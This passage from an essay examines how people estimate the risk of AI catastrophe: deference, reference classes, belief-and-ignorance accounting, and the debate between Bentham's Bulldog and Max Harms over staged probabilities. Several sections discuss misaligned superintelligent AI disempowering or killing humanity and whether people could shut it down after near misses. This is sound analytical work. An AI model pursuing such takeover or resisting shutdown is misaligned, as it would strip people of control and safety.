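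Deference involves some statistical reasoning, as Garfinkel argued, but the statistics are about the people one trusts. Those people may have reached their conclusion by either method, and anyone who defers to them adopts that conclusion along with its faults.

The founder of the snowshoe company shows that someone can take the outside view without being epistemically modest. On the first question he took the outside view, since he preferred a comparison with similar firms to a story about his customers. On the second he was less modest than Yudkowsky, since he stuck to his own judgement when Yudkowsky disagreed. One reader of Yudkowsky's chapter imagined that the founder didn't want to bet his company on a chain of reasoning that he had heard once and didn't trust.

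Evidence about one question is also of little use in answering the other. The study of Christmas shopping shows that people predict their own errands badly when they plan them in detail, but not that they would do better to adopt their neighbours' opinions. The jar of sweets shows that the average guess can beat most individual guesses, whether people counted the sweets in one layer and multiplied or remembered how many had been in similar jars. Someone who cites the shopping study as a reason to accept the majority opinion on AI has confused the two questions.

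### Saying which opinion is your own

Deferring causes a problem for anyone who later tries to count opinions. In Lewis's example, Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 80 percent and revises her own from 40 to 60. Charlie, who also starts at 40, averages Adam's 80, Beatrice's 60 and his own 40, and gets 60. The original estimates of 80, 40 and 40 average 53. Charlie has counted Adam's estimate one and a half times, and he can't tell, because Beatrice told him only her revised figure.

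The remedy is to keep two numbers, an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, which also accounts for other people's opinions and the likely flaws in one's own reasoning. Beatrice could say, "My independent impression is 40 percent, but all things considered I'd say 60." Charlie would then know to use the 40. Lewis notes that the independent impression is usually more useful to share, although the all-things-considered view is the one to act on.

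The habit is older than his essay. Commenters on *In defence of epistemic modesty* traced it to a 2008 post by Finney, and some of them already spoke of "impressions" and "beliefs". One described a distinction common at MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, between a person's "inside-view model" and their belief. Another proposed a middle stage, in which a person who has stated what their model implies corrects it using reference classes and doubts about the model before taking account of their peers. This stage makes it easier to see that an independent impression may rest entirely on statistics, so "inside view" is a misleading name for it.

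Keeping two numbers is also Lewis's answer to the worry about free riders. If everybody deferred, nobody would look for new evidence or notice when the experts were wrong. He compares this to investing in index funds, which works only because other people research what companies are worth. He says you can build your own model, argue for it in public, and still accept that you are probably mistaken. The economist Scott Sumner does this. He argues for his unorthodox views because he thinks this helps the profession, but he says that a dictator who shared them should carry out the consensus policy.

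A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* ran an unpublished simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight. Each person makes an observation with some error, then announces a mixture of that observation and the average of the guesses so far. The more weight people give the average, the more slowly the group gets to the right answer. Individual guesses were most accurate when people gave the average about 78 percent of the weight, and above that the group learned so slowly that everyone did worse. But if the others were deferring less than that, any one person did best by copying the average completely, so each person gains by deferring more than is good for the group.

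The commenter cautioned that the results depend on the model's assumptions, including that people announce a single number. If they announced their raw observations and kept the mixture for their own use, the group would lose nothing from their deference.

Reporting two numbers doesn't give anyone a reason to make the observation. A researcher who believes her theory is probably wrong may not want to spend ten years on it. Lewis concedes that people who do groundbreaking work may have to be overconfident, and he would treat this as a drawback for their community to limit. He imagines a division of labour in which overconfident people search for new ideas and more cautious people decide how much to believe them.

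## Is AI one more technology? Reference classes for catastrophe

No AI has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, which makes the chance of one hard for anyone to estimate. Some writers conclude that nobody can put a number on the risk. Others estimate it from past events that loosely resemble it, and still others think it is a mistake to treat AI as an exception to history.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

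In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. Inductive estimates come from a reference class of past cases, as when an insurer prices a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. Deductive estimates come from a reliable model, as when Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Subjective estimates come from the forecaster's own judgement, which she asks others to trust because she has been right before.

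Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class for extinction by AI, which they call "an event like no other", though they add that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to its next one. An insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts. Choosing a reference class is already hard for a Greek exit from the eurozone, where Tetlock suggests counting failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Extinction by AI is much harder to match with past cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

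Their example of a risk that people can estimate is an asteroid impact. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no equivalent physics for AI. Estimates based on the computation in a human brain rest on much less certain assumptions, and they don't address control.

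That leaves subjective estimates. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which group to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would have the better record under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

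Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions, so people can detect this kind of exaggeration for ordinary rare events. The stronger part of the argument is that they still wouldn't know whether someone who is good at forecasting dam failures is also good at forecasting extinction.

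Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates may be too high, such as that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict what people do. This rests on the political principle that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

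One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that a good policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible. This seems right. The burden of proof affects who bears the harm of a wrong guess, but not how large the risk is.

Another reader pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be near zero, but they would still need to watch for asteroids. The same caution applies to any count of past technologies. Nuclear weapons, for example, haven't destroyed humanity partly because people took precautions with them.

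### What "normal" means

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay whose title, *AI as Normal Technology*, sounds like a claim about reference classes. A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as something like a separate species. They compare it instead to electricity. A reader could easily take the argument to be that people have coped with earlier technologies, AI is a technology, and so people will cope with AI. (One reviewer of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would call a comparison of that sort the outside view.)

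In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and putting AI in the first group. They thought "AI as Technology" was a better title, but felt it wouldn't convey the contrast with people who expect superintelligence. The core of their view is a causal account of how a technology comes to affect society. A company trains a model and builds products with it, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. The speed of each stage is limited. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who interviewed Narayanan, summarises the idea as a claim that the pace of change depends on adoption rather than invention. On their view, faster progress in the laboratory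 wouldn't bring equally fast change outside it, even if AI began to improve itself.

So "normal" is mostly the conclusion of a causal argument, but it also draws on history in two ways. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their four stages from the classic theory of how innovations spread, which generalises from earlier innovations. They also recommend the framework as a "historically grounded default" to compare with accounts that treat AI as exceptional. A default that stands until somebody argues successfully against it is a generic prior, although this one has no number.

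They add that their view has an economic half and a safety half, whose arguments hardly overlap, and that a person can accept one without the other. The economic half is that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety half is that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't even seem particularly hard. The slow adoption of electricity is good evidence for the first half but almost none for the second, because nobody has ever had to control an electricity supply that might work against them.

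AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to the economic half in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It thought Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals choosing software to predict sepsis, when the boldest ones would set the pace. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a survey in which 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Both figures could be accurate, since they come from different questions. The dispute over how fast AI is spreading is largely about what to count.

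The forecasters' more important reply was that average adoption matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own products, and could use them to speed up AI research. METR's 2026 estimate of Anthropic's speed-up supports this part of the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that obstacles outside the laboratory will limit what the resulting AI can do. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself, so measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would test their view better than arguing about whether AI resembles electricity.

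Other critics dispute the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* observes that when machines replaced muscles, people turned to work that needed brains, and asks what they would turn to if machines replaced brains as well. On this view even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that the important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A review in Jotwell, a journal where scholars recommend each other's work, argues that AI is normal only in relation to the extraordinary claims of people who believe in AGI.

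These critics are partly objecting to the title, "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the word "normal" may have misled readers, and Kokotajlo found a similar problem with "outside view". A reader told that AI is normal can't tell whether to look for a way AI differs from electricity or for a flaw in the account of adoption.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff agreed that superhuman AI has no precedent but still used reference classes to estimate the danger. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), he collected every class he found useful and asked how often each led to extinction and how much of the available resources the newcomer took over. The table gives his weighted averages for the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives.

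| Reference class | Human extinction | Share of resources AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent or newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Products with serious defects, such as recalled cars and drugs | 2.3% | |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | |
| Governments and corporations, as entities more capable than any individual | | 20% |

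Depending on how he combined and interpreted the reference classes, his prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and his prior for AI controlling humanity's resources ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Changing only the method of averaging moves the extinction prior from about 4 percent, the arithmetic mean across classes, to about 0.03 percent, the geometric mean.

The choices within a class matter just as much, such as how intelligent an animal must be to resemble a superhuman AI. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which gives 50 percent if humans are the only species in the class. Freitas-Groff thought that other apes might also count as newly intelligent species, and he knew of no extinctions they had caused, so he also divided the figure by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6 percent. Dividing it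 by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent. If you count genera instead of species, two thirds of the large animals disappeared, and dividing by the four genera of great apes gives 17 percent.

Freitas-Groff also had to convert the history of a species into years of AI activity. If AI acted at the pace of early humans, it would cause practically no extinctions in its first fifty years. If it did as much as humans had done with the same amount of computation, fifty years would be plenty of time to cause them. He gave some weight to each assumption and used Cotra's estimates for the conversion.

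None of the earlier inventions in his reference class had caused extinction. He started with a standard rule under which an invention's chance of causing extinction could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of 50 percent. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1/(2*n* + 2). Depending on how he defined a threatening invention, *n* was about 7 or about 80, so the chance was 6.3 or 0.6 percent. He considered such figures upper limits, because the rule starts so high and ignores how long humans have survived.

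A clean record of this length is weak evidence of safety. Even if each of seven inventions had carried a 48 percent chance of ending humanity, people would have had about a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. Extinction would also have left nobody to count it, so the observed total would be zero however dangerous the inventions had been. Smaller disasters leave survivors who can count them, so their record is more informative.

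Freitas-Groff knew the objection that this is reference class tennis. He answered that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results shows a reasonable range, and that people can at least see which class someone needs to reach a high or low figure. The last answer is the best. His table shows that a person who thinks of AI as a new species should worry far more than one who thinks of it as a hazard like an asteroid. He thought the asteroid comparison gave too low a figure because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue goals, which is a causal reason for choosing between classes.

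The figures deserve less trust. Freitas-Groff called them rough, and the mean he reports for AI's future share of the economy, 30.5 percent, is impossible because his estimates run from 34 to 69 percent. He justified the method by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo, and Tetlock, but their evidence covers much more ordinary forecasts. He chose his weights by intuition. He also counts fifty years from the arrival of superhuman AI, so his range for 2070 makes sense only if such an AI arrives soon. His classes leave out the chance that nobody builds one, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered a central uncertainty.

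### The complaint that AI is always "different"

An anonymous writer disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no reference class. In a 2026 post, *But AI is Different*, which a friend published on Substack, the writer complained that people worried about AI escape every historical comparison by saying that AI is different in kind. When someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien than any population. When someone points out that no firm is firing its programmers to buy more computing power, they reply that a smarter system will get around obstacles that stop us. The writer argues that no evidence can count against the worry, because the imagined system can always be clever enough. The writer thinks this premise, more than any fact, explains why well-informed people's estimates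 of the risk run from 1 to 50 percent.

The complaint fits some arguments. A claim that sufficient intelligence will overcome any obstacle is useless as a forecast unless someone says how much is sufficient and when a system will have it. But the concerned participants in the 2024 study by Rosenberg and colleagues named findings that would raise or lower their estimates, so the complaint doesn't fit everyone who is worried.

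The part of the post headed "Outside view" quotes an analogy from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been reading about the Russian Revolution. The factions argued about the working class and the laws of history, and none foresaw what people now think mattered most for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. Patel wondered whether people debating AI are also asking the wrong questions. The analogy is a good reason for humility, but it is only one case. It also gives no reason to think the risk is low, because the revolutionaries failed to foresee what went wrong as well as what might have gone right.

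The writer also says that arguments from philosophy have a poor forecasting record, but gives no count. A stronger point is that historians still disagree about the causes of well-documented events, such as the end of slavery, so predictions about a system nobody has seen should be even less reliable.

A commenter that identified itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci, and admitted to having a stake in the question, replied that, by the same reasoning, people who can't tell which features of an unprecedented system matter have no better grounds for grouping AI with past technologies than for refusing to. Luci concluded that wide uncertainty and very high stakes favour caution. The first point is sound, but the conclusion needs a further argument, because caution also has drawbacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a government must justify them.

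Another commenter split the question into parts, as *Superforecasting* recommends. They thought past technologies are a pretty good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. But they didn't think we can conclude that AI can't automate all mental work just because electricity and television didn't, since there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. They saw no good alternative to conceptual arguments for questions about losing control of AI, and thought people shouldn't be too confident in their conclusions either way.

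### Lohn's proposal to separate evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks some of this disagreement comes from asking for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one third. But it could be as low as one sixth or as high as two thirds, depending on the three sides you haven't seen.

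Lohn uses two terms from an established branch of mathematics for these other answers. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. Ignorance is the difference between the two. He records the evidence for, the evidence against and the ignorance as three numbers that add up to one, and gets the probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides.

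| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| A sceptic about AI catastrophe | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| A person concerned about it | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

The last two rows are examples Lohn invented to match the medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2024 study. In them, two people see the same evidence for catastrophe but give probabilities 250 times apart, because the sceptic thinks he has strong evidence against it and the other thinks almost everything is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that this happened in the study, and the groups' own explanations suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

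The example also shows that a probability may rest on very little evidence. The concerned person bases her 25 percent on 0.2 percent of the evidence she would need. To state it as her probability, she must assume that the unknown 99.8 percent resembles what she has seen. Someone who says one third for the die makes the same assumption, treating the visible sides as a reference class for the hidden ones.

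Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Adding these questions would be useful and take little effort. The arithmetic for combining experts' answers is less reliable. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent if they assign the rest to ignorance, but only 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule, if they assign it to safety. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that people may be no more accurate at stating Belief than at stating probabilities.

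### From "no precedent" to "improbable"

If nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, there is less direct evidence for one, so in Lohn's terms Belief should be low. But the lack of precedent alone is not evidence against a catastrophe, so Plausibility can stay high. People who make the common inference from "it has never happened" to "it's improbable" are treating a lack of evidence for a catastrophe as evidence against one.

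The inference also assumes that there have been many occasions when such a catastrophe could have happened, and that they were like the present one in the ways that determine the outcome. When this is true, the inference is strong. For example, thousands of similar lifts have carried passengers safely, so the next one probably will too. By Freitas-Groff's rule, getting the chance of extinction down to 1 in 10,000 would take 4,999 earlier inventions that posed a real threat to humanity, and even his longest list has about 80. Adding harmless inventions such as wheelbarrows and zips would lengthen the list but provide no more evidence, because they could not have caused extinction.

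Another, much longer record is our species' survival for hundreds of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff cites an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord that puts the natural risk of extinction at about 1 in 400,000 a year, or 1 in 8,000 over fifty years. That record is strong evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which were there the whole time. But for nearly all of those years no machine could threaten anyone, so AI could not have caused a catastrophe. Applying the estimate to AI takes a separate argument, such as the tournament sceptics' claim that an AI could hardly reach everyone in remote places. That argument may be right, but it is about causes, and the lack of a precedent does not strengthen it.

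When people call something "unprecedented" but can't say which occasions they are counting, they usually mean "strange", and they are using the anti-weirdness heuristic. One way to check is to ask whether they would have said the same about the atomic bomb in 1940. Another is to ask for a count. Freitas-Groff made a crude one by listing inventions that might have seemed likely to transform the world, and he put the chance that such an invention did so within fifty years at about 18 percent. Both the list and the meaning of "transform" are his own judgements.

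Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate the risk, not that it is small, but their opening example could lead a reader to think it is small. They ask whether you would take them seriously if they gave an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, and assume you would first ask for evidence. One reader instead imagined that people had received very reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in twenty years. Given that news, few people would call the landing improbable or assume it was safe, even though it would be just as unprecedented. Companies are openly trying to build superhuman AI and publish measurements of their progress, so there is evidence about whether they will build it. The lack of a precedent leaves open what would happen after they succeed.

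## Several outside views in one argument: the reviews of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods will have goals nobody intended and will kill everyone on Earth. They therefore want a worldwide ban on building one until better methods exist.

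The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the danger is serious but that nobody can be nearly certain of the outcome. His review uses several of the inferences that people call the outside view. He also uses the phrase itself, in a sentence where it could mean any of them.

### Five stages

Bentham's Bulldog divided the path to catastrophe into five stages. For each stage, he estimated the chance that things would go wrong, assuming they had gone wrong at every earlier stage.

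| Stage | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| The usual training leaves them dangerously misaligned | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods don't fix this | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near miss leads people to shut them down | 40% | 3.2% |
| They are able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

The final figure is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. It leaves out other ways AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, which he puts at about another 8 percent. He doesn't find 2.6 percent reassuring, and compares it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old, which he guesses would carry about a 3 percent risk of death.

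Most of his reasons for the individual figures are causal. He expects near misses, for example, because an AI that wants power will probably want it before it is strong enough to take it. He originally put the last stage at 70 percent and raised it to 80 after learning that a trained AI model could probably run on a personal computer. With the other stages unchanged, this raised the total from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

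### Four general reasons for doubt

Before discussing the stages in detail, Bentham's Bulldog gives four general reasons to doubt extreme pessimism. The first is deference. In the surveys and the tournament described earlier, the median AI expert puts the risk at about 5 percent, and superforecasters usually put it below 1 percent. He admits that superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress and that some groups of them give figures closer to 28 percent. The medians are a fair argument against near-certainty, but the experts' figure is about twice his own estimate.

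He then appeals to the reference class of past predictions of human extinction, all of which were wrong. He doesn't count them, and he says the argument isn't decisive because the times really are different. As with Freitas-Groff's inventions, nobody would have survived to observe a different record. He uses the record for the narrower point that people easily come up with convincing extinction scenarios that don't come true. To judge how much that should lower the estimate of extinction risk from AI, we would need to know how many of those scenarios had persuaded well-informed people.

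His third reason, that the future is hard to predict, is a generic prior that pulls every estimate away from the extremes. He accepts that it applies to optimists too, so it should raise 2.6 percent as well as lower 99 percent. But ignorance doesn't always justify a middling estimate. *IABIED book review core arguments and counterarguments*, another review of the book, posted on LessWrong, gives the example of a lottery. People who have no idea which number will win can still be confident that theirs won't. Yudkowsky and Soares think goals compatible with human survival are a similarly tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have.

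Critics reply that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks can't learn general patterns, because far more of the possible networks merely memorise their examples. In practice, large networks learn general patterns reliably. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of what causes training to favour some goals over others before she can choose a starting probability.

Finally, he points out that the argument for doom has several contested steps and that the uncertainty compounds. This is decomposition, which belongs to the inside view in the original sense. It is also the reasoning that produced the 2.6 percent, so it adds no support for that figure.

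### "The outside view on each step"

Bentham's Bulldog also lists reasons to be more worried. Several people he respects give much higher estimates, including Toby Ord at about 10 percent, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20, and Lifland and Scott Alexander at about a third. He notes that high estimates affect an average more than low ones do. If you start at 1 percent, then decide there is a 90 percent chance that this is right, a 2 percent chance that the true figure is 30 percent, and an 8 percent chance that it is zero, your estimate rises to 1.5 percent. Similarly, if he gave Lifland's third a tenth of the weight and his own figure the rest, he would arrive at 5.7 percent.

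He replies that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves much of the argument for doom uncertain, so he would probably still end up near his own number. He adds that he is wary of deferring in this way because it would have worked badly for other existential risks. He also thinks the people with high estimates hold unusual opinions on several other subjects.

He doesn't explain what taking the outside view on a step involves. There are at least four possibilities:

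| What he might mean | Kind of inference | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Find how often each step happened in similar past cases | Reference class forecasting | None, because he gives no such counts |
| Adopt the estimates of the people he is answering | Deference | 10% to 33% |
| Give roughly even odds to every contested step | Generic prior | 3% |
| Start from the worried people's estimates and move each step halfway to even odds | Bias correction | 12% |

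In the last row, the overall estimate of one third corresponds to 80 percent at each of five stages. Halfway between 80 and 50 percent is 65 percent, and 0.65 to the fifth power is about 0.12.

Only even odds give a result close to his. His own five figures, which run from 30 to 90 percent, have the same product as 48 percent at every stage. But with even odds, the result depends on the number of steps. Elsewhere in the review he summarises the argument for doom in four steps, which would give 6 percent. Two steps would give 25 percent and ten would give 0.1 percent, without any change in the facts about AI.

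Perhaps he only meant that nobody can be sure of any of the steps. That is enough to answer someone who is nearly certain of doom, since even 90 percent at every step gives only 59 percent overall. But it doesn't help him against Lifland or Alexander, who are already far from certain.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in January 2026 with *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term Yudkowsky had coined about ten years earlier. Harms quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of the fallacy. People don't revise their expectations for the later stages enough when they imagine that the early ones have happened. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because they tend to choose middling probabilities, they can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages.

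Harms thought that taking the outside view on each step commits the fallacy. He imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. This person knows nothing in particular about 2093, so they decide that a 99 percent chance of survival "feels like a reasonable outside view". If every year gets 99 percent, the chance of surviving all hundred is about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of doom. If every year gets 99.9 percent, which sounds just as reasonable, the chance of doom is about 10 percent. Doom can therefore look likely or unlikely depending on whether the argument splits survival or doom into many steps.

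He added that dividing the question into stages is a kind of inside view, so it makes no sense to retreat to outside-view methods, "whatever that means", partway through. This goes too far as a general rule, because Tetlock's method moves back and forth between the two. But that method needs real base rates for the pieces, and Bentham's Bulldog didn't have them.

### How he defended the stages

In remarks that Harms quotes, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that people commit the fallacy but said that they also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of all the things an argument needs. He had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He contrasted his argument with a similar one by the forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump. In Silver's case, someone who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas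 Bentham's Bulldog thought a misaligned AI might still be unable to kill everyone.

Multiplying the chances of five events gives the chance that all five happen, provided each chance is estimated assuming the earlier events have happened. So the dispute is about whether he estimated them that way, and whether catastrophe requires all five.

Harms's best evidence concerns the second and third stages. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Yet Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic there partly because people could shape the AI's drives by reinforcement learning and read its written reasoning, and he had already relied on both methods at the second stage. He also mentions new methods, such as lie detectors for AI. Harms suggested merging the two stages, so that Bentham's Bulldog would have to defend a 91 percent chance that people solve alignment one way or another. Someone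 who found 70 percent more plausible for the merged stage would get a total of 8.6 percent.

Harms also objected to the 60 percent chance that people would shut down a misaligned AI after a near miss. He listed five conditions for this, including that people find the AI frightening, join forces against it, defeat it and then keep the technology banned. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's remark that five things that are each 80 percent likely have about a one in three chance of all happening. If people had only that chance of shutting the AI down, the total would rise to 4.4 percent. Harms was using the same multiplication he had criticised, and a defender could ask whether all five conditions are necessary and how much each makes the next more likely.

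According to Harms, the stages leave out some routes to disaster, such as a single rogue AI among many well-behaved ones, or people gradually losing control without a fight. A reader defended Bentham's Bulldog by arguing that any one stage going right would prevent doom. That is true if the five stages cover every route, but Harms doubted that anyone could be sure they did.

Harms and Bentham's Bulldog also disagreed about what the number should measure. Harms proposed replacing the five stages with two, that people might not build superintelligence and that it might turn out fine if they do. The book's title makes a claim only about the second. Harms called anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5 percent, given that people build it, "either overconfident or uninformed". Bentham's Bulldog's figures put that chance at 2.9 percent, but they allow for the possibility that a near miss leads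 to a shutdown. Harms thought much of the hope for a ban should count as agreement with the book, because people would be banning the AI for being dangerous. Without the near-miss stage, Bentham's Bulldog's figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent, which is above Harms's threshold.

### The median expert, and what "confident" means

Harms had written that Bentham's Bulldog was more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. A reader objected that the median estimate in a large survey was 5 percent, close to Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent. The reader also thought that expert forecasters usually predict better than specialists, and said the forecasters put the risk below 1 percent. Harms answered that he had meant only the factor of two between 2.6 and 5 percent, and that Bentham's Bulldog would be wiser to move toward Ord's estimate.

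Some evidence from other subjects supports the reader's preference for forecasters, but the tournament results so far give it less support in AI. Neither the reader nor Harms tried to work out how much weight to give the survey compared with the forecasters.

They also meant different things by "confident". Harms considered someone who puts the risk at 2.6 percent very confident, because that person is 97.4 percent sure that there will be no such catastrophe. The reader called people confident if they thought their estimate couldn't be far wrong, which made Bentham's Bulldog less confident than Yudkowsky. A second commenter suggested that many people judge confidence against a starting point. For example, people would call it wildly overconfident to give an obscure blogger a 55 percent chance of becoming president, even though the figure is close to even. Harms promised to ask Bentham's Bulldog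 which sense he had meant.

The second commenter's sense of the word depends on a generic prior, and Harms showed how much a prior can matter. Suppose Yudkowsky starts with an 80 percent probability of doom and Bentham's Bulldog with 0.2 percent. Evidence that multiplies the odds of doom by about 25 moves Yudkowsky from 4 to 1 in favour to 99 to 1, or 99 percent. It moves Bentham's Bulldog from 499 to 1 against to about 20 to 1 against, or 5 percent. They interpret the evidence identically in this example, so they disagree only because their priors differ.

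The same commenter thought it was still fair to challenge someone's final figure. If a person put their chance of being murdered within a year at 62 percent, the commenter would mention the murder rate without needing to know their reasons. Harms agreed that this can work for murder because sane people share roughly the same starting point. The murder rate is drawn from a very large number of cases. Failed predictions of extinction can't provide a similar base rate, because nobody agrees on which of them resemble the prediction about AI.

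### The internet, nuclear energy and biotechnology

The LessWrong reviewer aimed to present the book's arguments and the critics' replies as fairly as possible. According to a commenter who quoted the passage, the reviewer used "outside view" to mean thinking of advanced AI as another highly advanced and impactful technology, like the internet, nuclear energy or biotechnology. The commenter strongly objected that the reviewer had picked one reference class, or really just an analogy, and labelled it the outside view.

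The commenter was right, because three technologies are a very small class and the quoted description doesn't give the outcome readers should take from them. Even one of the three can be hard to interpret. Bentham's Bulldog had cited the reaction to Chernobyl as a precedent for shutting down a dangerous technology. Harms replied sarcastically, because many nuclear plants kept running after the accident and people are still building new ones.

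The reviewer replied to the commenter that the conclusion was "probably the weakest part of the post". They had found it hard to reconcile the two sides after describing them, and had asked Google's AI model Gemini to write the conclusion. Gemini's version recommended treating AI like cars or electricity, where predictions of doom are usually wrong, but the reviewer considered this too optimistic. They described their own version as an attempt at a middle ground, in which AI was risky but wouldn't end the world.

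By this account, the reviewer wanted a moderate answer and chose a comparison that gave one. By contrast, Fox told Kahneman's textbook team how other teams had fared before anybody knew what the answer would be. A reviewer who wanted a frightening answer could just as easily have chosen the arrival of humans on new continents.

Readers of both reviews also compared species, discussing particular cases without calling this the outside view. One took comfort from mushrooms, which have lived alongside far more intelligent humans without either wiping out the other. Under Harms's essay, a reader observed that people who build a house don't exterminate all the ants in the yard. Another replied that farmers do exterminate them with pesticides, and that hydroelectric dams destroy many species over a wider area. The first reader answered that most species have survived humans, so the comparison suggests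 a risk but can't justify 99 percent, a modest conclusion that both could probably accept.

### Whether naming the move changed anyone's mind

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't appear to have changed his estimate because of Harms's objection to "the outside view on each step". He recorded only one revision, to the last stage, and gave a fact about computers as the reason. Harms had talked and exchanged emails with him, and had asked what period the first stage covered and what would count as a warning. He answered that the stage covered any time until the very distant future, and that a warning might be the first murder committed by an AI. Harms doesn't report asking what he meant by the outside view.

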